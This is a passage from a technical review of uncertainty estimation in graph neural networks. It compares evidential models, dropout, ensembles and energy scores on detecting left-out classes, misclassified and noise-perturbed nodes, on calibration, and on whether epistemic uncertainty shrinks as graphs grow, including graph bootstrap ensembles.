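Stadler and colleagues added an ensemble of ten GCNs and their own Graph Posterior Network in 2021. Their "aleatoric" score is the negative of the highest averaged class probability. Disagreement between predictions also lowers that probability, so the score behaves like total uncertainty. It appears as "confidence" in the tables below. For dropout and ensembles, the epistemic score is the variance of the class probabilities. For evidential models, it is the negative of the total evidence, which ranks nodes exactly as vacuity does.

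They also tested energy, a score that needs only one ordinary GCN. If sₖ is the score of class k before softmax, then

energy = −log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Adding 3 to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 3. Energy therefore keeps information that softmax discards about the size of the scores. Higher energy should indicate an unfamiliar node.

| Method and score | CoraML | Amazon Photos | OGBN Arxiv |
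|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, confidence | 81.7% | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| GCN, energy | 83.2% | 79.6% | 64.5% |
| Dropout, confidence | 81.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |
| Dropout, variance | 71.7% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Ensemble, confidence | 81.9% | 82.7% | 65.9% |
| Ensemble, variance | 74.2% | 88.5% | 70.8% |
| Graph Posterior Network, confidence | 83.3% | 82.7% | 66.3% |
| Graph Posterior Network, evidence | 86.3% | 92.0% | 74.8% |

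The Graph Posterior Network's evidence score did best on all three graphs, beating the better of the ensemble's two scores by 4.4, 3.5 and 4.1 points. Accuracy on the known classes was similar or slightly lower.

The ensemble's variance beat dropout's on every graph, including by 18 points on Amazon Photos. On Amazon Photos and OGBN Arxiv, it also beat the single GCN's best uncertainty measure by about 6 points, so disagreement between ensemble members can rank unfamiliar nodes well even if it is small. On CoraML, however, the ensemble's variance did worse than the confidence of a single GCN.

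The Graph Posterior Network depends heavily on spreading evidence along the edges. Before this step, its evidence score had an AUROC of 81.0% on CoraML, 76.6% on Amazon Photos and 62.2% on OGBN Arxiv, lower than the AUROC of the single GCN's confidence on all three datasets.

The networks also differ in how far they spread information. A two-layer GCN reaches nodes two steps away, while the Graph Posterior Network repeats its PageRank update ten times. APPNP is a closer match to the Graph Posterior Network. It is an ordinary classifier that predicts each node's class from the node's own features, then spreads the predictions by the same kind of update. In an ablation on CoraML validation nodes, APPNP's confidence had an AUROC of 84.8% and the Graph Posterior Network's evidence 87.3%, a smaller gap than the 4.6 points between the Graph Posterior Network and the GCN on test nodes. Part of the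 apparent benefit of evidence may therefore come from wider spreading, and an ensemble of APPNPs would be a stronger baseline than an ensemble of GCNs.

### Misclassified nodes

Evidential methods lose most of their advantage when the task is to find the network's errors. These AUROCs are from Stadler and colleagues and cover six of their eight graphs.

| Graph | GCN, confidence | Dropout, confidence | Dropout, variance | Ensemble, confidence | Ensemble, variance | Graph Posterior Network, confidence | Graph Posterior Network, evidence |
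|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 81.0% | 81.4% | 65.5% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| CiteSeer | 74.6% | 74.8% | 64.1% | 74.4% | 68.2% | 75.9% | 74.2% |
| PubMed | 81.2% | 80.5% | 72.7% | 81.3% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 75.4% |
| Amazon Photos | 87.9% | 89.5% | 78.5% | 88.1% | 76.1% | 87.2% | 83.4% |
| Coauthor CS | 89.5% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 89.5% | 86.6% | 85.7% | 81.6% |
| OGBN Arxiv | 77.9% | 78.1% | 71.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 72.7% |

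On all eight graphs, the ensemble's confidence was within 0.3 points of the single GCN's. Dropout gained up to 1.6 points on some graphs and lost up to 1.0 on others. The Graph Posterior Network did slightly better than the single GCN on CiteSeer but 3.7 points worse on Coauthor CS.

Epistemic scores such as variance and evidence did worse than confidence for every method in the table, so they are low-priority choices for this task even when they detect left-out classes well.

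Zhao and colleagues got a more favourable result for evidential methods with dissonance, which measures conflict between the evidence for different classes. On Cora, dissonance in their full model had an AUROC of 82.4%, compared with 79.6% for an ordinary GCN's entropy and 76.9% for the best dropout score. The plain evidential GCN, which has no kernel prior, reached 81.5%, so the prior was not responsible for the advantage. On all six graphs, dissonance beat the ordinary GCN's entropy, which beat every dropout score.

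However, entropy may understate how well an ordinary GCN's probabilities can identify misclassified nodes. Consider two nodes with class probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If both are well calibrated, each prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong, and confidence is 0.6 for both. But the entropies are 0.67 and 1.23 nats, because entropy also depends on how the remaining 40% is divided among the other classes, which does not affect the chance of error. A fairer comparison for dissonance would therefore include the GCN's confidence and the gap between its two highest probabilities.

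The size of the dissonance result on PubMed is also uncertain. The full model's AUROC is 73.3% in the main table but 69.9% in the ablation, and the ordinary GCN's is 68.5%, so the lead could be 4.8 or 1.4 points.

### Perturbed features

Evidential methods outperform the baselines most on nodes whose features the experimenters replaced with noise. On CoraML, the Graph Posterior Network's evidence score before spreading had an AUROC of 89.5% for Bernoulli noise and 100% for Gaussian noise. The ensemble's best scores were 63.6% and 64.9%.

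These figures are not directly comparable, because Stadler and colleagues had a feature-only score for their own model but none for the GCNs. After the spreading step, the Graph Posterior Network's best AUROCs fell to 58.0% and 56.5%, below the ensemble's. A low AUROC here can be appropriate if the neighbours still identify the node's class.

Counting the words in each node's features would provide another baseline. Papers in CoraML contain an average of 50 words from a vocabulary of 2,879, and none contains more than 176. Bernoulli noise switches each word on with probability 0.5, so a perturbed paper has about 1,440 words. The word count would therefore separate real papers from noise almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. The same count works on CiteSeer and PubMed, where the evidence score reached 80.1% and 84.1%. It would work less well on Amazon Photos, because some real products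 have every word in the vocabulary. Gaussian noise is even easier to detect because it produces negative values, which real word counts never have.

The Graph Posterior Network's advantage in accuracy is more impressive. On CoraML nodes with Gaussian noise, it classified 81.5% correctly, compared with 21.0% for the ensemble and 18.3% for dropout. On Amazon Photos, it reached 88.3% and the ensemble 20.3%. In the Graph Posterior Network, a corrupted node has almost no evidence of its own, so its neighbours' evidence determines the prediction. A GCN has no such safeguard, and the noise can easily dominate its average over neighbours. If the word features are zeros and ones, a 50-word paper has a feature vector with a norm of about 7, whereas Gaussian noise gives one with a norm of about 54.

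The gap persisted when many nodes were corrupted. With Gaussian noise on 80% of CoraML nodes, the Graph Posterior Network's accuracy fell by less than 5%. The baselines' accuracy fell by more than 50% with noise on only 20% of nodes, and they became more confident as it fell. Averaging ten GCNs does not help much if they all respond to the noise in the same way.

Stadler and colleagues also moved edges at random. Aleatoric uncertainty then rose for all models, as it should when more neighbours conflict, while the Graph Posterior Network's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. They regard this as reasonable because the average evidence in a neighbourhood does not change. However, this epistemic score would not warn users that the edges had become unreliable, which they might want to know.

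Random noise and random edges are fairly artificial. Bazhenov and colleagues use structural splits, in which models train on dense neighbourhoods and are tested on sparse ones. These splits leave the data intact and are closer to what might happen in practice. They would also be a harder test for models that spread evidence, because a node with one neighbour can draw on few nearby nodes.

### Evidential probes and propagated scores

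The newest broad comparison in this report, by Yu and colleagues, covers 14 methods on eight graphs. It uses five sets of left-out classes per graph, so the results depend less on which classes were left out. The table gives each method's average rank by AUROC, where 1 is best. GNNSafe, from 2023, spreads a GCN's energy scores along the graph's edges.

| Method | Left-out classes | Misclassification |
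|---|---|---|
| GCN, entropy | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| GCN, confidence | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| GCN, energy | 9.1 | 13.0 |
| GNNSafe | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| Dropout GCN | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Ensemble of GCNs | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Evidential GCN | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Evidential GCN, vacuity spread along edges | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Graph Posterior Network | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues' model | 5.8 | 12.6 |
| Basic probe | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Regularised probe | 3.8 | 3.5 |

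For left-out classes, an ensemble ranked no better on average than the entropy of a single GCN, and dropout ranked worse. The plain evidential GCN ranked slightly below dropout. Spreading its vacuity along the edges improved its average rank from 9.5 to 4.9, and spreading the energy score the same way improved its rank from 9.1 to 6.0. These results suggest that spreading matters more than whether the GCN is evidential.

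Averaging scores over neighbouring nodes can help so much because it reduces noise. Suppose a score has normally distributed noise and detects unfamiliar nodes with an AUROC of 75%. Replace each node's score with the average over itself and three neighbours. If the four nodes are all familiar or all unfamiliar, and their noise is independent, the noise halves and the AUROC rises to 91%. The gain on a real graph would be smaller, because a GCN already mixes features between neighbours, and neighbours' errors are correlated.

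Neither this comparison nor the two earlier studies include a baseline that spreads an ensemble's variance in the same way. This is the most important missing baseline, and it would take almost no extra computation. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the evidential methods' lead comes from evidence and how much comes from the spreading.

The Graph Posterior Network ranked far ahead of the ensemble on both Amazon networks, but behind it on CoraML (9.4 against 7.6) and CiteSeer (11.0 against 9.4). In the 2021 comparison, it had clearly beaten the ensemble on CoraML. Either its advantage on CoraML depends on which classes are missing, or the two studies ran the methods differently enough to reverse the order.

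The regularised probe, which adds an evidence estimate to an already trained GCN, had the best average rank, but its AUROC varied widely between datasets. In the setting with the last classes left out, it was 95.1% on Coauthor CS, 84.0% on OGBN Arxiv and 68.4% on PubMed. Without the two regularisation terms, the probe's average rank was 9.2, about the same as dropout's.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences. In the misclassification column, the basic probe ranked 3.0 and a GCN's confidence ranked 5.4, although the probe uses the GCN's class probabilities, apart from a small constant that Yu and colleagues add to stabilise the Dirichlet distribution. They say that all the models perform similarly on this task. The table still shows that scoring a single GCN by confidence instead of entropy improved its rank by 4.5 places, more than replacing the GCN with an ensemble did.

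*Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) took a different approach, using models that predict a set of plausible class probabilities instead of a single distribution. Its best conventional baseline for left-out classes was an ordinary ensemble, which agrees with the order of ensembles and dropout in both tables above. Evidential scores are also unreliable in some cases, and Meneghini and colleagues (2026) got a chance-level result with them for left-out classes on PubMed.

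### When neighbours differ

The comparisons so far used homophilic graphs. In the eight graphs that Stadler and colleagues used, 65% to 93% of edges join nodes of the same class, which favours any method that spreads evidence along those edges.

Under extreme heterophily, where every unfamiliar node has three familiar neighbours and every familiar node has three unfamiliar ones, the averaging in the calculation above lowers the AUROC from 75% to 25%. Averaging over the four nodes still halves the noise, but three of the four values now come from the opposite group. Real heterophilic graphs are rarely this extreme, and a left-out class could still form clusters even if the known classes do not.

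Dropout and ensembles do not explicitly assume that neighbours share a class, but their scores can still be unreliable when neighbours differ. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, ensemble disagreement on Chameleon was much worse than chance at detecting left-out classes, although the aleatoric score worked fairly well. On graphs where neighbours often differ in class, the joint density of Fuchsgruber and colleagues is a more natural competitor to these baselines than a model that averages evidence across neighbours.

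For now, total uncertainty is probably the safer choice on a heterophilic graph, with a check on validation errors before trusting any score that depends on neighbours.

### Calibration

Evidential models have no obvious advantage in calibration. In the ablation by Stadler and colleagues on clean CoraML data, the Graph Posterior Network had an ECE of 12.8%, compared with 8.5% for APPNP. Their accuracies were similar, at 81.6% and 82.2%.

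A change that improves calibration can worsen OOD detection. One variant of the model spreads the logarithms of the pseudo-counts instead of the pseudo-counts themselves, which lowered the ECE to 8.8% and raised accuracy to 82.9% but reduced the AUROC for left-out classes from 87.3% to 70.9%. Taking logarithms shrinks the difference between nodes with some evidence and nodes with a great deal, so the variant retains less information about how familiar a node is.

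Increasing the probability that the PageRank walk returns to its starting node from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the ECE from 12.8% to 8.3% but hardly changed detection of left-out classes. A single published ECE therefore describes only one configuration of an evidential model.

The baselines do not reliably correct miscalibration, since ensembling barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) of the GCNs that Vieira and colleagues tested on citation networks. All these methods' probabilities can be rescaled using validation nodes, and this should be done before comparing their calibration. However, the Graph Posterior Network stayed well calibrated under Gaussian feature noise when the baselines did not, and rescaling on clean validation nodes would not fix a GCN that has become more confident about corrupt data.

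### Choosing nodes to label

The three main comparisons above do not test active learning, in which a researcher uses a model to choose which nodes to label next. A score that detects unfamiliar nodes well may still be a poor basis for that choice.

An isolated paper has high vacuity under the kernel prior because it is not connected to any labelled paper. Labelling it does little to help a GCN classify the rest of the graph, since the paper passes no messages to other papers. The Graph Posterior Network similarly tends to select nodes outside the largest connected part of CoraML.

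Mutual information is better justified in theory for choosing which nodes to label, because it estimates how much a node's label would reveal about the weights. But the estimate is poor when ensemble members barely disagree or when disagreement mainly reflects the dropout mask. A direct test would use each score to choose the same number of nodes to label, retrain the same GCN, and compare its accuracy with the accuracy from labeling randomly chosen nodes.

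### Scores, tuning and repeated runs

The Graph Posterior Network's lead over the ensemble depends on which uncertainty score the ensemble uses. On CoraML, the lead is 12.0 points if the ensemble uses variance and 4.4 if it uses confidence. On Amazon Photos, where variance is the better score for the ensemble, the lead is 3.5 points with variance and 9.3 with confidence. A user without examples of unfamiliar nodes would not know which score to pick. The Graph Posterior Network's evidence score was better than its confidence on all three graphs, and this consistency is a practical advantage.

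The studies also measure disagreement differently, Zhao and colleagues with mutual information and Stadler and colleagues with variance. For dropout on Amazon Photos, their AUROCs for left-out classes were 58.7% and 70.1%, respectively. The experiments also differed in dropout rate, number of passes and left-out classes, so the gap does not show that variance is better. Future studies could report both measures from the same forward passes.

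There is also a probable sign error in the appendix by Stadler and colleagues. It defines the epistemic uncertainty of dropout and ensembles as

1 / Σₖ Var(pₖ)

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Uncertainty should rise with variance, but this expression falls. Using it as printed would reverse the ranking and turn an AUROC of 70% into 30%.

The published results suggest that the experiments scored uncertainty in the right direction. Dropout's epistemic AUROC for misclassification was above 50% on all eight graphs and reached 89.9% on Coauthor Physics. If the experiments had used the printed formula, these values would mean that the passes agreed more about wrong predictions than about correct ones. That is implausible, because mutual information had an AUROC of 84.1% on the same graph in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The released code is the place to confirm the direction,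 and anyone reimplementing the score should use the variance itself.

Tuning can matter even more than the score. Zhao and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 93.4% for left-out classes on Amazon Photos in their own experiments, but only 69.1% when Stadler and colleagues ran it with a kernel-prior weight one hundredth as large. The classes and data splits also differed, but dropout's best AUROC fell only from 84.5% to 80.9%. The model's success evidently depends on details that a user would have to get right without seeing the unfamiliar nodes.

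Zhao and colleagues adapted their model to the three larger graphs, using 64 hidden units and early stopping, but left the baselines at settings that Kipf and Welling had chosen for other data. On Amazon Computers, the full model classified 84.0% of nodes correctly, compared with 79.6% for the dropout GCN. Some of the difference in uncertainty may simply come from the full model being a better-trained classifier.

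Stadler and colleagues reported OOD results for several configurations of the Graph Posterior Network on CoraML and OGBN Arxiv. On CoraML, the AUROC for left-out classes ranged from 84.1% to 88.7%, a spread about as wide as the model's 4.4-point lead over the ensemble. They did not simply choose the setting with the highest AUROC, but they report no similar search for the GCN baselines. Yu and colleagues likewise tuned their probe on one OOD setting and used recommended values for the competitors.

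The results are less reliable than the number of runs suggests. Stadler and colleagues averaged 100 runs for most graphs but used only one set of left-out classes per graph. Each ensemble combines ten networks, so 100 trained GCNs make ten separate ensembles. On OGBN Arxiv, they trained only ten GCNs, which make one ensemble, so its misclassification result has no error interval.

The variation can be large compared with the differences between methods. On Amazon Computers, Yu and colleagues report an AUROC of 83.3% ± 6.1 points for the regularised probe. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 6 points across independent runs, each needs about 18 runs before a 4-point difference is twice its standard error. Running both methods on the same splits and left-out classes, and analysing the paired differences, would usually require fewer runs.

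## Whether the estimates shrink as data grow

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so it should fall as a model gets more data about the same process. A score that does not change as data grow can still rank nodes usefully, but its size does not measure a lack of knowledge. The comparisons in the previous section cannot reveal this fault because they do not vary the amount of training data.

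### The requirement

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) sets out two conditions for epistemic uncertainty when examples are independent. Average epistemic uncertainty should never rise as the number of examples grows, and it should fall at some point. With unlimited examples, the predicted distribution should shrink to a single point at the true class probabilities, leaving only aleatoric uncertainty.

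Bayesian inference about a biased coin meets both conditions. With starting parameters of (1, 1) for heads and tails, 6 heads in 10 tosses give parameters of (7, 5), and the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.14. If there are instead 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the parameters are (601, 401) and the standard deviation is 0.015.

An uncertainty score that falls as data grow is not necessarily a good estimate. A formula that gives every input an uncertainty of 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, produces a falling score that depends only on the number of examples, not on what they contain. A model can also become more certain of the wrong probabilities as it trains on more data.

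### Why one graph cannot test it

An image dataset can be enlarged with more examples from the same source, but adding nodes to a graph also adds edges, which change the inputs to existing nodes. The larger graph may also come from a different process. For example, a random-graph model can give each node ten neighbours on average, whatever the size of the graph. With 2,000 nodes, it links each pair with probability 0.005, so keeping half the nodes leaves each with about five neighbours on average, compared with ten in a 1,000-node graph generated directly by the model.

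Meneghini and colleagues therefore require a projective model. Removing nodes from a large graph generated by such a model leaves a graph with the same distribution as one the model generates at the smaller size. They also require each training set to contain the previous one. They then apply the two conditions of Bengs and colleagues to epistemic uncertainty averaged over the nodes. Cora and similar benchmarks are single graphs with no known sampling process, so nobody can sample larger versions of them to repeat the experiment.

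### Why OOD detection cannot replace the test

OOD detection depends on how a score ranks nodes after training on one graph, so it does not test the requirement, which concerns how the score changes as the graph grows. A model that always gives familiar nodes a score of 0.2 and unfamiliar ones 0.4 has an AUROC of 100%, but its uncertainty never shrinks. Another model's uncertainty might shrink as it should on familiar nodes but fall just as fast on unfamiliar ones, which gives an AUROC of 50%. Paplhám and colleagues showed that the two goals also have different ideal scores.

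The PubMed results of Meneghini and colleagues show that a good AUROC is weak evidence of which type of uncertainty a score measures. The table gives the AUROC of the aleatoric and epistemic scores in each test, and total uncertainty never had a higher AUROC than both.

| Model | Left-out classes, aleatoric | Left-out classes, epistemic | Bernoulli noise, aleatoric | Bernoulli noise, epistemic | Gaussian noise, aleatoric | Gaussian noise, epistemic |
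|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Posterior Network | 73.0% | 76.9% | 59.3% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 64.2% |
| The same, with a penalty on encoded features | 72.4% | 76.4% | 59.6% | 64.0% | 55.9% | 65.8% |
| The same, with a penalty on evidence | 77.1% | 85.7% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| LOP-GPN | 78.1% | 65.1% | 44.6% | 68.9% | 58.8% | 76.7% |
| CUQ-GNN with APPNP | 69.3% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 94.2% | 99.4% |
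| CUQ-GNN with a GCN | 71.7% | 59.1% | 61.3% | 55.4% | 85.8% | 94.5% |
| CUQ-GNN with attention | 70.9% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 54.0% | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues' model, no teacher | 62.7% | 50.0% | 67.9% | 28.8% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues' model, with teacher | 61.1% | 50.7% | 67.7% | 30.8% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Ensemble of ten GCNs | 72.8% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 60.4% | 8.3% | 37.5% |

The epistemic score was the better detector of Gaussian noise in all nine evidential models, but of left-out classes in only three and of Bernoulli noise in only four. A high AUROC does not prove that a score measures missing knowledge, because by that standard the epistemic score of Zhao and colleagues' model would measure it perfectly in one test and not at all in another.

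### The general case against evidential losses

An ordinary classifier can learn the true class probabilities from labels by minimising a proper scoring rule such as NLL. Bengs and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that an evidential model has no equivalent target for its distribution over those probabilities. A coin's true probability of heads, for example, is one fixed number, so no dataset contains a sample of different values from which to learn a distribution. The width of the distribution must therefore come partly from a prior. Bayesian inference needs a prior too, so a defender of evidential methods can accept this argument. The important question is whether the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

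Without a prior, the usual evidential losses are lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point. For the coin, that point is 0.6 after ten tosses and after a million, with no uncertainty in either case. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues extend this result to regression and counts in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). In their simulation, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. However, published evidential models add a regularisation term, which keeps the distribution from collapsing.

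The regularisation term creates a different problem. It charges each training example for moving away from the prior, so more examples bring more copies of the prior and its influence does not fade. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive the exact optimum. For the expected negative log-likelihood, starting parameters of 1 and a regularisation weight λ, it is

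α = 1 + η/λ

where η holds the true class probabilities for that input. For the coin with λ = 0.1, the optimum is (7, 5), which is also the Bayesian answer after 6 heads in 10 tosses. But the evidential optimum is still (7, 5) after 1,000 tosses. The regularisation weight acts as a fixed number of imaginary observations. It also affects the aleatoric estimate, which should depend only on the data.

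The formula gives every familiar input the same total evidence, 1/λ, so at the optimum a node that resembles hundreds of labelled nodes has the same vacuity as one that resembles three.

Shen and colleagues also found errors in two of the three proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which treated the entropy of a single point as zero instead of minus infinity. After correction, the theorem about very small regularisation weights no longer holds, but the one about large weights can be extended to every fixed positive weight. In experiments on real data, evidential models became more accurate with more training examples, while their mutual information stayed almost constant.

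One possible fix is to reduce λ as data accumulate. With λ = 1/N, the formula for the coin gives exactly the Bayesian posterior. Bengs and colleagues anticipate this fix and object that something outside the model would then control its uncertainty, but their simulation suggests that the fix works for coins. With a weight of 10 and a fair coin, the entropy of the fitted distribution fell from 8.19 bits after 1,000 tosses to 4.87 bits after 100,000. These values match a calculation that counts the prior once for the whole dataset instead of once per toss, which has the same effect as dividing λ by N.

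The objection is stronger for graphs because N is a single number, while some nodes have many informative labels nearby and others have almost none. Reducing λ lowers uncertainty everywhere, regardless of where the new labels helped.

Jürgens and colleagues propose a standard that varies from input to input. The evidential distribution for an input should match the spread of predictions from many ordinary networks, each trained on a newly drawn training set of the same size. They approximated this spread with 100 training sets in a two-class simulation, and the evidential distributions were far from it at every regularisation weight they tried, from 0 to 0.5.

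Their theorem is weaker than the simulation because it shows only that some weight and some input give a mismatch, so a different weight might work. A defender can also reject the reference as a standard, because it depends on the network and the optimiser, and Jürgens and colleagues do not regard it as the true epistemic uncertainty.

Evidential methods could still be good at OOD detection, because the formula describes inputs like those in training and does not determine the evidence for unfamiliar ones. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that these methods do well because detection needs only relative scores. Shen and colleagues compare them to energy-based detectors, which also learn a large total score for familiar inputs. On CIFAR-10 images, detection improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, although a smaller λ lowers the model's reported uncertainty about familiar inputs.

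### Evidential models on growing graphs

Meneghini and colleagues extend the theory to nodes. They show that the main graph losses, up to a scaling factor and a constant, are all versions of

KL( Q ‖ Q_y ), where Q_y(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · p(y | θ)^ν

Q is the predicted distribution over class probabilities θ, and y is the node's label. Q_y is the Bayesian posterior after ν observations of that label. For the Graph Posterior Network and CUQ-GNN, ν = 1/λ and the optimum is again α = 1 + η/λ, but η depends on the whole graph. With λ = 0.001, every node has 1,000 units of evidence regardless of graph size. LOP-GPN mixes distributions with this fixed amount of evidence, and disagreement between neighbours can only increase its epistemic uncertainty.

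This result does not apply to the model of Zhao and colleagues, because its prior gains evidence from every nearby label. If the number of labelled neighbours grows without limit, the distribution shrinks to a point, at least with dropout off. But that point depends on the mix of labels around the node, which need not match the node's true class probabilities. The original model also uses dropout, and the disagreement between dropout passes need not vanish if the dropout rate is fixed.

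To test these predictions, Meneghini and colleagues generated graphs from two projective models. Both give each node a hidden position between 0 and 1. In the exponential-decay model, the probability of an edge is exp(−15 × distance), which is 22% at a distance of 0.1 and 5% at 0.2. The block model divides the positions into seven groups, with edge probabilities of about 85% within a group and 2% between groups. A node's position also influences its 12 noisy features and which of seven equally common classes it belongs to.

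For each model, the experiment used 20 independent graphs of 10,000 nodes, along with smaller versions made from the first 500, 910, 1,657, 3,017 and 5,493 nodes of each. Training used 5% of the labels, or about 25 in the smallest graphs and 500 in the largest.

On the exponential-decay graphs, epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant as the graphs grew for the Graph Posterior Network, its variants and CUQ-GNN. It fell for both versions of Zhao and colleagues' model but was still far from negligible at 10,000 nodes. Changing λ on the same 10,000-node graph substantially changed the aleatoric estimates. Results on the block model were similar.

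Some of these networks were poor classifiers, which weakens the evidence from their flat curves. On the exponential-decay graphs, the Graph Posterior Network averaged 55.5% accuracy, and the version with a penalty on evidence averaged only 15.8%, barely above the 14.3% expected from guessing. CUQ-GNN with APPNP is a better test because it reached 94.0%, and its epistemic uncertainty did not fall either.

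Trained networks can also be far from the theoretical optimum. On PubMed, the formula implies an epistemic uncertainty of roughly 0.001 nats for the Graph Posterior Network, but the measured average was 0.000005. LOP-GPN averaged 0.181 on the same dataset, about 36,000 times as much. Values this far apart cannot all measure how much knowledge about PubMed is missing.

### Graph bootstrap ensembles

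As an alternative, Meneghini and colleagues propose ensembles whose members train on different versions of the graph. A bootstrap simulates drawing new datasets by resampling the available one. Bagging resamples training examples, but the graph version keeps every node, feature and label and resamples only the edges.

1. For each node, find the 20 most similar nodes.
2. For nodes i and j, calculate the share of the nodes similar to i that have an edge to j, and the share of those similar to j that have an edge to i. The average of the two is the edge probability.
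3. Draw every possible edge at random with its estimated probability. Repeat this to get 25 graphs.
4. Train four networks from different random seeds on each graph, which gives 100 networks.

If 5 of the 20 nodes most similar to i link to j, and 7 of the 20 most similar to j link to i, the shares are 0.25 and 0.35. The edge between i and j then appears in each new graph with probability 0.3, whether or not it exists in the original graph.

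This design splits epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Let p̄_b be the average prediction of the four networks trained on graph b, and p̄ the average of all 100. Then

resampling part = H(p̄) − average of H(p̄_b) over the graphs

seed part = average of H(p̄_b) over the graphs − average of H(p) over all the networks

Suppose there are only two graphs, with two networks each. The networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 on one graph, and 0.5 and 0.3 on the other. The graph averages are 0.8 and 0.4, and the overall average is 0.6. The resampling part is 0.086 nats and the seed part is 0.027 nats, which add up to the usual mutual information of 0.113 nats.

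Four seeds are too few to cleanly separate variation between seeds from variation due to resampling. When the spread is small, the seed estimate includes only about three quarters of the true variation between seeds, and most of the rest is counted as resampling variation. The two estimates were similar in the experiments. If they were exactly equal, the true contribution of the seeds would be nearly twice that of resampling.

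### Results for the ensembles

The table shows how much the epistemic uncertainty of bootstrap ensembles fell between 500 and 10,000 nodes.

| Network | Exponential-decay model | Block model |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 94% | 94% |
| APPNP | 91% | 92% |
| Attention network | 61% | 34% |

In simple statistical models, mutual information is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so twenty times as much data would reduce it by 95%. The GCN came close to this rate, but the attention network did not. On the block model, the attention network's decline was uneven, mainly because its seed part did not fall steadily. The aleatoric estimates of all three networks levelled off at similar values, as they should if they reflect real ambiguity in the labels.

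The estimates from ordinary ensembles of ten networks, trained on the original graph from different seeds, did not consistently shrink as data grew for either model. This fault is separate from the close agreement that Vieira and colleagues found, since disagreement can be small and still fail to shrink.

Meneghini and colleagues credit resampling for the improvement, but it is hard to see how resampling would reduce the seed part, which is the disagreement within each group of four networks. Each group is an ordinary ensemble trained on a single graph, yet disagreement within the groups fell as the graphs grew, while disagreement between the ten networks on the original graph did not. Differences between the 25 graphs cannot explain the fall, because the seed part excludes them. The resampled graphs were also much like the originals. At 10,000 nodes in the exponential-decay model, nodes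 had an average of 1,244.9 neighbours before resampling and 1,243.9 after.

The procedure used the nodes' hidden positions to find similar ones, an advantage that no real application would have. The bootstrap ensembles were also more accurate. On the exponential-decay graphs, attention networks averaged 93.1% accuracy with resampling and 73.1% without, so the ordinary ensembles may have trained badly. A fairer comparison would find similar nodes from the observed edges and tune both kinds of ensemble at every graph size.

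Evidence for the second condition, that predictions approach the true probabilities, is weaker still. Meneghini and colleagues compared the bootstrap ensembles' predictions with those of networks trained on new graphs from the true process. They measured the average distance between the two distributions on a scale where 1 means that each is certain of a different class. For GCNs on the exponential-decay model, the distance was about 0.21 at every size, equivalent to moving 21 percentage points of probability from one class to another. It was about 0.29 for APPNP, and for attention networks it rose from 0.45 to 0.62. They regard the first two results as good agreement, but the distance should approach zero if both distributions are converging to the same correct probabilities, and in those two cases it hardly changed.

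No one has proved that graph bootstrap ensembles meet the two conditions, and Meneghini and colleagues call them candidates for consistency. They cite a 2025 result by Jain and Bates that bootstrap mutual information approaches its Bayesian counterpart for independent data under suitable conditions, but no such result exists for graphs. The bootstrap also keeps the labels fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about which nodes happened to have labels, which could be considerable with only 25 labeled nodes.

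### From synthetic to real graphs

The generated graphs are far denser than most real ones. Their average number of neighbours per node grew with the graph, from 62 to 1,245 in the exponential-decay model, whereas a paper in CoraML has about five. Each node gains labelled neighbours as a dense graph grows, but most papers in a citation network may gain hardly any, so their uncertainty could fall much more slowly even with a perfect method.

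The bootstrap also distorts real graphs. Without hidden positions, it measures similarity by how many neighbours two nodes share, which is unreliable when most nodes have only a few. On CiteSeer, resampling reduced the average share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own class from 71% to 33%. PubMed is a single connected graph, but its resampled versions averaged about 1,279 separate pieces.

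These distortions probably hurt the classifiers. On CoraML, the bootstrap ensemble of GCNs classified 68.7% of ordinary nodes correctly, compared with 81.6% for the ordinary ensemble. Although the bootstrap ensemble had the best results on growing synthetic graphs, its epistemic score detected left-out classes on PubMed with an AUROC of only 56.8%, compared with 73.3% for the ordinary ensemble.

The bootstrap also takes a lot of computation. Creating the 25 graphs took 33 seconds for CoraML and about 2.3 hours for OGBN Arxiv, not counting the time to train the 100 networks. The networks can train in parallel, and running them one at a time for prediction keeps memory use low.

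The experiments do not include an ordinary dropout GCN. The closest model is that of Zhao and colleagues, but its prior also changes with the graph, so its falling uncertainty does not show what dropout contributes. Adding an ordinary dropout GCN would take only one training run per graph. The comparison should include a version whose weight decay is inversely proportional to the number of labels, as the variational derivation requires, and another that learns its dropout rates.

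One could partly test this on real data by keeping a citation graph fixed, adding labels in nested sets and retraining each method at every step. This would show whether predictions vary less across dropout passes and ensemble members as labels accumulate, without requiring a model of how the graph arose. It would not show what happens as the graph itself grows, and uncertainty need not vanish, because the edges would remain a single noisy observation.
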